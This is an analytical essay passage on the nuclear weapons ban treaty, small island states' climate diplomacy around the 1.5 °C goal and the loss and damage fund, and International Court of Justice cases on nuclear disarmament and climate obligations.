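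The disagreement depends on two unknown probabilities: how likely deterrence is to fail, and how much more likely a major war would be without it. Mabhongo told the 2026 conference that keeping nuclear weapons in perpetuity without ever using them "defies credibility". Whether it does depends on the annual risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent every year, the chance over a century would be about 1 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle which annual figure is closer, because even with an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one.

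So Mabhongo is right if the annual risk is anywhere near 1 per cent, and the near-misses presented in Vienna make that hard to rule out. But a ban would make the world safer only if abolishing the weapons did not lead to large conventional wars, or to a race to rebuild them in a crisis. Kmentt reasonably asks governments to weigh the new evidence on consequences in their cost-benefit analysis, though that evidence concerns how bad a failure would be and is little help in estimating how likely one is.

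### Other objections, and the replies

Opponents also say that the treaty cannot eliminate any nuclear weapons unless the states that own them join. Kmentt calls this circular, since the states making the argument are the ones refusing to join. He points out that the bans on biological and chemical weapons came before the elimination of stockpiles and gave it a legal basis. But the main possessors took part in negotiating those bans, and the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. The landmine ban is a closer parallel because it went ahead without the great powers, although no army thought its country's survival depended on landmines.

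The objection about verification concerns the inspection of ordinary members. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA checks mainly the nuclear material that a country declares. Iraq had such an agreement while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. The IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Critics complain that the 2017 ban treaty accepts the older standard. Kmentt replies that it does so only for countries that had no Additional Protocol when they joined, and that those with one must keep it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires no more than the older standard of any country. The critics are right that the drafters missed a chance to raise the minimum, but the new treaty does not lower it.

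A criticism that is harder to answer is that the treaty puts pressure mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby parliaments, banks and voters in the Netherlands or Japan, but can do very little of that in Russia, China or North Korea, so a successful campaign might weaken only one side. Kmentt replies that the treaty is directed at the weapons, not at any alliance, and that open debate is how democracies work, as it is with climate change. The imbalance remains, however. A better answer is that the treaty has so far had too little effect on Western arsenals for the imbalance to matter, though its supporters are unlikely to want to make that argument.

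Finally, critics predicted that the ban would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty by dividing its members and offering them a rival treaty. Some lawyers worried about the ban's Article 18, which preserves members' obligations under other agreements only where those obligations are consistent with the ban. Kmentt argues that the ban carries out the duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the nuclear powers caused the division by neglecting that duty.

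The record since 2017 mostly supports him. No country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in favour of the ban. Its review conferences in 2022 and 2026 failed over Ukraine and Iran, and the ban hardly came up in 2026, when Inter Press Service found only a few brief references to it in the final draft. That draft was, however, the first at these conferences to mention the human and environmental harm from nuclear tests, which ICAN credited to campaigning by affected communities.

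### What has changed since 2017

The treaty's supporters look strongest in public opinion. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). They randomly assigned respondents to read policy arguments against the treaty, messages suggesting social pressure to oppose it, or, in the control group, neither. In the control group, about 75 per cent supported the ban, 17.7 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided. None of the arguments or messages turned the majority against it.

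*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022) reports a similar experiment that the three researchers ran with Americans. Most respondents supported the ban too, but information about who was refusing to join swayed them more than policy arguments did. In a Dutch survey by Michal Onderco and colleagues in 2021, respondents were also keener for the Netherlands to join if NATO allies or nuclear-armed states did so. The nuclear powers' united refusal may therefore reduce support more than their arguments about verification do.

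These experiments measure the opinions people give when their answers have no consequences for them. They do not show that many voters would choose a government on this issue, or that support would survive a warning that the country might lose its alliance with the United States. Japan's government has not changed its position. It did not attend the 2025 meeting, despite strong domestic pressure to do so after Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, the Arms Control Association reported. It was absent again in 2026.

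Some investors have reacted to the treaty. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, and mentioned the change in international law. The number of financial institutions with investments in such companies fell from 338 in 2021 to 260 in early 2025, according to reports by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX, but the reports do not establish why institutions sold. Norway's state fund excluded these companies more than a decade before the treaty existed, and since 2022 several European investors have relaxed their rules on arms makers. The companies also still have plenty of work. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $91.4 billion on nuclear weapons in 2023, 13.4 per cent more than the year before, according to ICAN figures cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW 3MSP overview and reflections*. Divestment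 also affects only companies with private shareholders, and those companies are mostly Western.

The treaty may have influenced how governments talk about nuclear threats. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its members condemned all nuclear threats, whoever makes them. That November, the G20 leaders' declaration, which Russia accepted, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia's threats had alarmed many governments regardless of the treaty, so the treaty explains at most part of the G20's wording. Even so, Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons in 2024.

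The umbrella states have mostly moved away from the treaty. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands observed the first meeting of its members in 2022, but no NATO government attended the third in 2025. Sweden and Finland have joined NATO. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki 川崎, 2026) reports that politicians in Japan are discussing whether to relax the rule against bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Australia has moved slightly towards the treaty. Its Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign once in government, and after winning the 2022 election it changed Australia's UN vote on the treaty from no to an abstention. The American embassy in Canberra warned publicly that the treaty was incompatible with US nuclear protection. Australia has still not signed, though it sent the deputy speaker of its lower house to observe the 2026 conference.

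The treaty's members are countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons and nuclear protection, with the partial exception of Kazakhstan, which joined in 2019 while belonging to a Russian-led alliance. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm may spread rapidly once about a third of states have adopted it. The treaty has passed that threshold, but countries are now joining more slowly. It had 50 members by October 2020 and 73 by March 2025, and gained only two more in the next twenty months. Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition, support from the states whose absence would compromise the goal, remains entirely unmet.

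## Small island states and the 1.5 °C climate goal

Small island states have had to win over the large emitters in climate talks where any government can object, because a treaty among countries with hardly any emissions would leave the sea rising as fast as before. The countries that banned nuclear weapons in 2017, by contrast, could write their treaty without the nuclear-armed states. In 2015 the island states got a goal of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement, and in 2022 they and other developing countries won a fund for climate damage. But the world is about to pass 1.5 °C, and the fund has only a tiny fraction of the money it would need.

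### An alliance without an office

Twenty-four island states, led by the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago, founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990 to negotiate as a bloc over the planned UN climate convention. It now has 39 members in the Pacific, the Caribbean, Africa and Asia. Some, such as Belize and Guyana, are low-lying coastal countries rather than islands, and two, the Cook Islands and Niue, do not belong to the UN. The other 37 make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. Yet the members together have less than 1 per cent of the world's people, land, output or greenhouse gas emissions, according to *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012).

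The Alliance has no charter, fixed budget or permanent secretariat, according to Wilkinson and Gmeiner's *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (2025). One member chairs it, recently for two years at a time, and that country's UN mission in New York does the office work. Antigua and Barbuda spoke for the Alliance at the 2021 annual conference of the climate convention's members (COP26), Samoa at COP29 and Palau at COP30. Experienced negotiators can stay on when the chair passes to another country. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, for example, was still lead negotiator in November 2025, when Palau was chair.

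Many island delegations have only one or two people, while a climate conference runs dozens of negotiations in parallel. Members therefore divide up the subjects, and one country's delegate speaks for all of them on a subject such as adaptation or carbon markets. They reach common positions mostly by consultation. Some negotiators also work in more than one group. Ourbak and Magnan describe in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (2017) how Ian Fry, who represented Tuvalu at the Paris conference, also spoke for the Least Developed Countries there, which helped get the islands' positions into a second bloc's statements.

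Outsiders supply much of the Alliance's expertise. Its first chair, Robert Van Lierop, was an American lawyer serving as Vanuatu's UN ambassador, and Fry is Australian. Lawyers from FIELD, a London organisation, advised the Alliance from its early years. Scientists from Climate Analytics, a Berlin institute, have briefed its negotiators, partly with German government money. Without such help, a ministry with a handful of staff could hardly check a claim about emissions overnight, but the help makes the Alliance dependent on donors it also negotiates against.

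The Alliance gained its own seat on the bureau, the committee that helps run the negotiations. Until then, only the five UN regional groups had seats. In 1994 the Alliance also submitted the first draft of a protocol with binding emission cuts, three years before governments agreed on one in Kyoto.

### How 1.5 °C became a demand

In 2008 the Alliance began to demand that governments keep warming below 1.5 °C, while the European Union (EU) and other large economies were discussing 2 °C. Both figures refer to the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since the late nineteenth century. Scientists average the rise over about twenty years, so a single hot year does not break the limit.

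The extra half degree matters a great deal to islands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, later estimated that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 per cent at 2 °C. Reefs shelter atolls from waves and feed the fish that islanders eat. Sea level in 2100 would also be about ten centimetres higher at 2 °C than at 1.5 °C.

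At COP15 in Copenhagen in December 2009, the leaders of about thirty countries drafted the Copenhagen Accord. It recognised a limit of 2 °C and mentioned 1.5 °C only in its last sentence, as something to consider in a review due by 2015. Island states disagreed about whether to accept it. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, whose cabinet had met under water that October to publicise the danger to low-lying countries, urged delegates to support it. Fry, speaking for Tuvalu, compared the money the accord offered to thirty pieces of silver. Because Tuvalu and a few other governments objected, the conference could only "take note" of the accord rather than adopt it.

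Tuvalu could do this because the convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule and so decide by consensus. For the same reason, the islands cannot outvote an oil exporter the way supporters of the nuclear ban outvoted NATO. In 2011 Papua New Guinea, an Alliance member, and Mexico proposed allowing a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Fifteen years later, COP31 again postponed the question of decision-making, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026).

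In 2010 the Cancún conference adopted the 2 °C limit and ordered a review of whether to tighten it, which the island states used to keep the 1.5 °C goal under discussion. The Alliance helped bring about a "structured expert dialogue" as part of the review, in which delegates questioned more than 70 experts between 2013 and 2015. The two facilitators, one Swiss and one Chinese, concluded that limiting warming to 2 °C would not keep everyone safe. They advised governments to stay as far below 2 °C as possible, though they found the science on 1.5 °C less solid. Saudi Arabia resisted drawing any formal conclusion from their report. As with Sweden's group of seismologists, the findings were harder to dismiss because the large states had taken part.

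By the time negotiators met in Paris in late 2015, more than a hundred countries supported the 1.5 °C goal. Many belonged to the Least Developed Countries group or to the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which the Maldives had founded in 2009.

### The High Ambition Coalition and the Paris bargain

Even a hundred supporters could not get the goal adopted while major emitters opposed it. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, set out to divide the opposition. He had seen the flash of an American hydrogen bomb test when he was nine and had campaigned against nuclear weapons for much of his career. From July 2015 he met privately with a small group of ministers from rich and poor countries, and this group became the High Ambition Coalition. They wanted the agreement to recognise 1.5 °C, set a long-term goal for cutting emissions, require reviews of national plans every five years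 and create a single system for tracking every country's progress.

On 8 December, four days before the conference ended, the EU announced that it had joined forces with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states in the coalition. The United States joined the next day and Brazil on 11 December. Canada and Australia also joined.

The coalition could claim more than a hundred members only by counting the 79 as a bloc, and many of them had already supported 1.5 °C. Its main contribution was to bring together developed and developing states, which were usually divided. China and India never joined, but they could no longer claim to speak for the developing world when they resisted the goal. Brazil's decision to join especially damaged their position because it had bargained alongside them in Copenhagen. The United States and the EU had their own reason for taking part, since they wanted China and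 India to accept regular reviews.

The Paris Agreement, which the conference adopted on 12 December, aims to hold warming to "well below 2 °C" and to pursue "efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C".

In return, the island states conceded on liability. They wanted the treaty to recognise loss and damage, the harm that remains after countries have cut emissions and adapted as far as they can, and they got a separate article on it, Article 8. But the United States and other rich countries feared claims for compensation, and the decision that accompanies the treaty states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Nobody published the terms of a trade, but the islands accepted this sentence in the same few days that the United States accepted the 1.5 °C goal.

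The concession applies only to Article 8, and several island states, including the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, formally declared that joining the treaty did not waive their rights under other international law. This left room for the court cases they later supported. The islands also failed to get easier access to public grants for adaptation. Fry, quoted by Ourbak and Magnan, called the agreement "a good outcome, albeit not a great one".

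### From an insurance pool to the loss and damage fund

Compensation was one of the Alliance's oldest demands. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on its behalf an international insurance pool to pay low-lying countries for losses from sea-level rise. Industrialised countries would have paid for it according to both their wealth and their emissions:

country's share of the bill = ½ × (its share of the group's national income + its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions)

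Under the formula for the proposed insurance pool, a country with 40 per cent of the contributing countries' income and 50 per cent of their emissions would have paid 45 per cent of the total. The drafters adapted the formula from a treaty on nuclear accidents. The 1992 climate convention mentions insurance, but governments did not create the pool.

Progress was slow for the next thirty years. In November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, COP19 set up a body to study loss and damage but gave it no money to pay for any. At COP26 in 2021, developing countries asked for a fund, but the conference agreed only to a series of discussions. Developing countries won the fund a year later at COP27 in Egypt. The islands had pressed for it for three decades, but they needed the backing of a much larger bloc, the Group of 77, which is the main bloc of developing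 countries. Pakistan, which had just suffered disastrous floods, chaired the group, and its members stayed united. The EU gave way near the end of the conference, followed by the United States. Governments formally established the fund on the first day of COP28 in November 2023 (Thwaites, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, 2026).

The 1991 formula would have set how much each rich country owed. Contributions to the new fund are voluntary, and after $661 million in initial pledges at COP28, governments promised only about $144 million more in the next two years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* put the total at $822 million in April 2026. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) gives the fund's accounts for July, when its board met in Manila. The board members for developing countries, who have an interest in a high figure,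 estimate the need at hundreds of billions of dollars, as reported in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. Independent estimates vary widely but are also in the hundreds of billions.

| Loss and damage fund | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Total pledges, April 2026 | 822 million |
| Resources available, July 2026 | 474 million |
| Pledges without a signed agreement, July 2026 | 197 million |
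| Signed but not yet paid, July 2026 | 128 million |
| Set aside for the first round of projects | 342 million |
| Requested by countries in that round | 2.8 billion |
| Estimated economic losses in developing countries, 2025 | 395 billion |

The fund can therefore meet about 12 per cent of the requests in its first round. Total pledges, which will take years to spend, equal about 0.2 per cent of one year's estimated losses. At the Manila meeting, developed countries rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026, and the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027. By mid-July 2026 it had paid nothing to affected communities. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) blames the delay largely on the World Bank, which houses the fund.

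### Warming since the Paris Agreement

Long-term warming has reached about 1.4 °C, and 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. In its *Submission on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States* (2026), AOSIS expects a lasting breach by the 2030s. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carry out their national plans. Global emissions in 2035 would have to be 55 per cent below 2019 levels to be in line with 1.5 °C, but the plans would cut them by about 15 per cent.

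When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming for the century was between 3 and 3.5 °C. Projections have since fallen, but much of the drop comes from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. It is very hard to tell how much the agreement contributed, let alone its reference to 1.5 °C.

The islands can point to a clearer effect on emissions targets. The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. The report, published in 2018, found that the world would have to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Many governments and companies then adopted that date as a target, but global emissions still reached a new record in 2024.

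The Alliance of Small Island States has kept the 1.5 °C goal but now asks that any overshoot be small and brief, with warming back well below 1.5 °C by 2100. Reversing the overshoot would require countries to remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. It would come too late for some of what the goal was meant to protect, because cooling would not quickly restore dead reefs or lower the sea level.

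### COP30 and COP31

Fiji went to COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 to defend the 1.5 °C goal, its chief negotiator recalls in *Defending ambition in Belém* (Michael, 2026). The Alliance asked for a yearly process to respond to the gap between the goal and governments' plans, but got the "Belém Mission to 1.5", a year of consultations ending in a report. Developing countries also wanted rich countries to triple adaptation funding to about $120 billion a year by 2030. The conference called for a tripling by 2035 but didn't specify the amount to be tripled, according to Devex's *What moved, what stalled, and what's next after COP30*.

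Governments at COP30 could not agree to mention fossil fuels, so Brazil promised to write a "roadmap" outside the formal process for moving away from them. AOSIS's *COP30 Concludes with Essential Progress to Limit Climate Action* (2025) called the result "imperfect, but necessary for progress".

The islands had reason to hope for more at COP31 a year later. Australia had wanted to host the conference with Pacific countries. Türkiye hosted it instead, in Antalya, but Australia's energy minister, Chris Bowen, presided over the negotiations, and ministers held a preparatory meeting in Fiji, with a session for leaders in Tuvalu. Pacific governments sought a commitment on fossil fuels, more money for adaptation, and contributions to the Pacific Resilience Facility, their own regional fund.

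The main text, the "Antalya Pact", did not mention fossil fuels. Its only firm number on energy was an aspiration to capture carbon dioxide on the scale of a billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to Solomon Times' *Pacific states were right to refuse a weak COP31 deal* (2026), which summarises an article by Michael. The pact repeated the promise to triple adaptation funding, again with no starting figure. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. COP31 was the first COP since Copenhagen to end without a final agreement, according to Menon and Jackson's *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (2026).

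Governments did adopt 46 of nearly 60 other decisions, including one on the global goal on adaptation. Talks on that goal had failed in June, which the Alliance called "completely unacceptable" at the time (quoted in Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026)). But governments postponed the talks that mattered most for 1.5 °C, on cutting emissions faster and on what national plans should contain. PINA's *No deal* (2026) reports that Pacific countries also went home without new pledges for their regional fund.

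Michael argues that the islands were right to refuse the pact, because each conference starts from the text of the last one. Accepting it would have made it the most they could hope for at COP32 in Addis Ababa. Because they refused, they can still demand at least what governments promised at COP28 in 2023, which was to move away from fossil fuels. This argument seems right about the text, and the pact offered so little money that the islands lost little by turning it down. But a veto can only protect an existing promise, and governments had done little to carry out this one.

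### Splits within the Alliance

Not all of the Alliance's members refused the pact. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' climate policies, draw on unnamed sources in the negotiations. In their account, some island states and the EU told the presidency, in the High Ambition Coalition's name, that they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. Other island states then joined Arab and other developing countries in opposing the roadmap's inclusion.

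The two sides also disagreed about the numbers. Michael writes that more than 130 countries wanted the pact to include the commitment to move away from fossil fuels, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the EU's demand for the roadmap. The convention has just under 200 members, so about thirty countries must be in both counts. The demands differed slightly, which may explain part of the overlap. Some countries also probably supported the commitment while belonging to a bloc that opposed the roadmap, as members of the Alliance could.

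Small island states have long had differing interests in climate talks. Papua New Guinea, Suriname and Guyana have large forests and want payment for preserving them. Singapore has a huge port and worries about rules on shipping fuel. Guyana has also become a major oil producer since 2019, and Trinidad and Tobago has long exported gas. Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives consist almost entirely of low-lying atolls, so their survival as countries is at stake, while Cuba or Belize can at least move people inland. At the Paris climate talks, the Pacific island states held their own separate meetings.

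To see whether the Alliance was breaking up, Betzold and colleagues counted the written proposals that it and its members sent to the climate talks between 1995 and 2011. Until 2005, most came from the Alliance as a whole. After that, most members sent at least one of their own, especially on forests and emission targets. On adaptation and finance, members still mostly spoke through the Alliance. They concluded that the Alliance remained cohesive, but noted that public documents don't show what happens in private meetings. A country that sends its own proposal on forests may simply be adding detail on a subject that other members care less about.

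The dispute at COP31 was more serious because it concerned fossil fuels, the main cause of the climate change that the Alliance exists to fight. Its members could still agree on the 1.5 °C goal, but not on insisting that the conference's main text name the fuels that countries must stop burning to reach it.

### Did the large states give anything up?

Small island states have an unusually strong moral case because they did almost nothing to cause climate change and may lose their territory to it. Political scientists who studied the Alliance's early successes gave much of the credit to this argument, along with good science, unity and skilled leaders. The argument has worked best when agreeing required little of other countries. Rich countries accepted a temperature goal without national quotas, but they have paid very little into the loss and damage fund.

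The Paris Agreement's entry into force also shows how little the islands could do alone. The agreement needed ratification by 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of the world's emissions. Fiji ratified first, and other islands quickly followed. Ourbak and Magnan think this put moral pressure on the major emitters. It may have, but the islands' own emissions added very little towards the emissions threshold. The United States and China, which together produced about 38 per cent of emissions, joined at the same time in September 2016 under their own arrangement.

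Critics argue that large states accepted 1.5 °C because it did not bind them. The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a plan for cutting emissions and to update it every five years, but each country decides how much to cut and faces no penalty for missing its target. On the last day of the Paris talks, American officials found that the text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and had this changed to "should", because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice.

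This explains most of what happened in Paris, but not why some governments opposed the 1.5 °C goal so strongly. Large emitters resisted it for seven years, and at COP24 in 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C. These governments presumably expected others to judge their policies against the goal.

A binding goal would probably have kept the largest emitters out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The islands gained more from a weak promise by nearly every country than they would have from a strong promise by countries that emit little. The goal also gave them a standard to use outside the negotiations. In its July 2026 submission, the Alliance argues that failing to submit a national plan in line with 1.5 °C may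 be "an internationally wrongful act". The island states had earlier made that argument before the International Court of Justice.

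## Going to the International Court of Justice over nuclear weapons and climate

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's main court. Its fifteen judges decide by majority, and no country can veto their decisions. In 1996 the Court gave a divided opinion on nuclear weapons, and in 2016 it turned away the Marshall Islands' cases against three nuclear-armed states. In 2025 it gave a unanimous opinion on climate change, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of about 300,000 people.

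### Two routes to the Court

One state can sue another at the Court only if both have consented, and the judgment binds them both. They can agree to submit a single dispute, or join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court. A state can also make a standing declaration that it accepts lawsuits from any other state that has made one. Well under half of the UN's members have done so, and many of their declarations contain exceptions.

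The other route is an advisory opinion, a non-binding statement of the law. Nobody is sued, so no state has to consent. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, which the Court discusses in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the Court about any legal question. Other UN bodies need the Assembly's permission and can ask only about their own work. A single state cannot request an opinion, but it can try to win a vote in the Assembly, where the great powers have no veto.

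### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The nuclear question came from the World Court Project, a campaign that grew out of an idea promoted by Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), associations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists led the campaign. They needed governments to put the question to the Court for them. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. The non-aligned states, led by Indonesia, planned a broader request from the General Assembly that year but dropped it under Western pressure. They tried again in December 1994 and won by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions.

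The Court refused to answer the WHO because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's work, but it answered the General Assembly on 8 July 1996. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* lists how each judge voted.

| What the Court found | Judges for and against |
|---|---|
| No rule of international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
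| No rule bans it completely and universally | 11 to 3 |
| Any threat or use must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot say whether it would be in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7 |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion | Unanimous |

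Only fourteen judges took part because one seat was vacant, and they split evenly. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* explains that in a tie the president in effect votes twice, as Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria did here. Three of the seven judges who voted no did so because they thought using nuclear weapons was unlawful in every circumstance, so ten of the fourteen accepted that it would at least generally be unlawful. But the exception for a state's survival mattered more to the nuclear powers, because they say they keep the weapons for that situation.

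The unanimous finding on disarmament went further than many lawyers had expected. The judges read Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a duty to finish disarmament negotiations, not only to pursue them. Malaysia built its yearly General Assembly resolution on the finding, and the Marshall Islands later based its lawsuits on it, but the nuclear powers did not start the negotiations.

### The Marshall Islands against nine nuclear-armed states

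On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states. Its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, led this effort too, a year before the Paris climate talks. The country asked the Court to rule that the nine had failed to negotiate disarmament and to order them to start within a year. It did not seek compensation for the American nuclear tests on its territory.

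Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan had made standing declarations accepting lawsuits at the International Court of Justice. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to consent, and none did. It also sued the United States in an American federal court, which dismissed the case. Its case against Britain relied on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires negotiations on nuclear disarmament. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that the duty to negotiate was also customary law, which arises from states' general practice rather than from a treaty.

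The Court did not consider those arguments because it ruled, on 5 October 2016, that there had been no legal dispute between the Marshall Islands and India, Pakistan or the United Kingdom when the cases began. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case it was eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, broke the tie (Fietta, *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*).

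The majority said that a dispute exists only if the country being sued knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its position. The Marshall Islands pointed to its speech at the 2014 Nayarit conference, where it had said that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority found this too general, because the Marshall Islands had not named any country or specified what any of them had done wrong. Britain had not attended the conference. The Marshall Islands also cited the two countries' UN votes on disarmament, but the majority answered that a vote on a long resolution does not show a state's view on each point in it.

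The dissenting judges replied that the majority had invented this test. Vice-President Yusuf, of Somalia, argued that awareness had no basis in the Court's earlier decisions, and that a dispute with Britain had begun to form and could develop fully during the case (Yusuf 2016, *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*). He had voted with the majority against hearing the Indian and Pakistani cases, which is why the British vote was closer. Judge Crawford wrote that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever rejected a case outright for this reason (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*). In his view, the Marshall Islands had joined a long-running dispute between many non-nuclear states and the nuclear powers, and did not have to notify each opponent separately.

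Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, says that the Court "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The make-up of the bench gives this some support, since all eight judges in the majority in the British case came from nuclear-armed states or from countries under American nuclear protection. But so did two of the dissenters, James Crawford of Australia and Peter Tomka of Slovakia, and a judge's nationality does not prove motive.

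A diplomatic note to each government before filing would probably have met the majority's test, but it might not have been enough for the cases to proceed. Judge Tomka found that a dispute existed but still voted against hearing the cases, because he thought the Court could not judge one country's failure to negotiate when the others needed for the talks were absent. The Marshall Islands also had little chance of suing Britain again, because in 2017 the British government changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also took part.

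### From a classroom in Vanuatu to the General Assembly

In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the Court. Vanuatu's government agreed to lead. Palau had announced a similar plan in 2011 but never got it to a vote.

Vanuatu assembled a core group of 18 states to draft the request. The group included Germany, Portugal, New Zealand, Singapore, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and Liechtenstein, so opposing governments could not treat the request as a complaint by islands or poor countries. The draft named no country. It asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm by failing to do it.

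More than 130 states co-sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023. The United States had not supported the idea, as its delegate recalled three years later, but neither it nor any other large emitter asked for a vote, which it would have lost.

Other small island states had meanwhile found a way to seek a court's opinion without going through the Assembly. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty creating an international organisation, the Commission of Small Island States, with the power to request opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. In May 2024 the tribunal told the Commission that greenhouse gases count as pollution of the sea, which members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control. Guiao and Santos (2026) write in *One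 Year Later* that this opinion and one by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights built momentum for the ICJ's. Russia still argues that the tribunal had no right to give its opinion.

### What the Court said about climate change

The ICJ received 91 written statements in its climate case, and 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings in December 2024, the most in any of its advisory cases, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026). Several large emitters argued that the climate treaties alone set their duties. On that view, a country that left the Paris Agreement would no longer be bound by most of those duties.

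All fifteen judges rejected this in the opinion of 23 July 2025. They held that customary law also requires every state to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with others in doing so. A state must act with "due diligence", which means using all the means at its disposal. What this requires depends on the best available science and the state's resources. A government can also breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The Court added that producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidising them may be a wrongful act.

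The Court treated limiting warming to 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal that governments have agreed under the Paris Agreement, and noted that even this much warming is not safe (IISD, *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action*). Each country still writes its own climate plan, but the plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and be able to contribute adequately to the goal. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* therefore calls 1.5 °C legally binding, while Russia says that it is only a political aim. The Court's reasoning is closer to the first view. States have a binding duty to make a serious effort towards 1.5 °C, but exceeding that level would not by itself put every state in breach of the law.

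A state that breaches its duties must stop, and may also have to make full reparation for the harm, which can include compensation, and promise not to repeat the breach. The injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. That is hard when nearly every country has contributed to warming, though the judges said it was not impossible. They did not find that any particular country had broken the law.

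The court also addressed the islands' survival as states, saying that a country need not redraw its maritime boundaries as the sea rises and would not necessarily cease to be a state if it lost its land.

### The General Assembly's response

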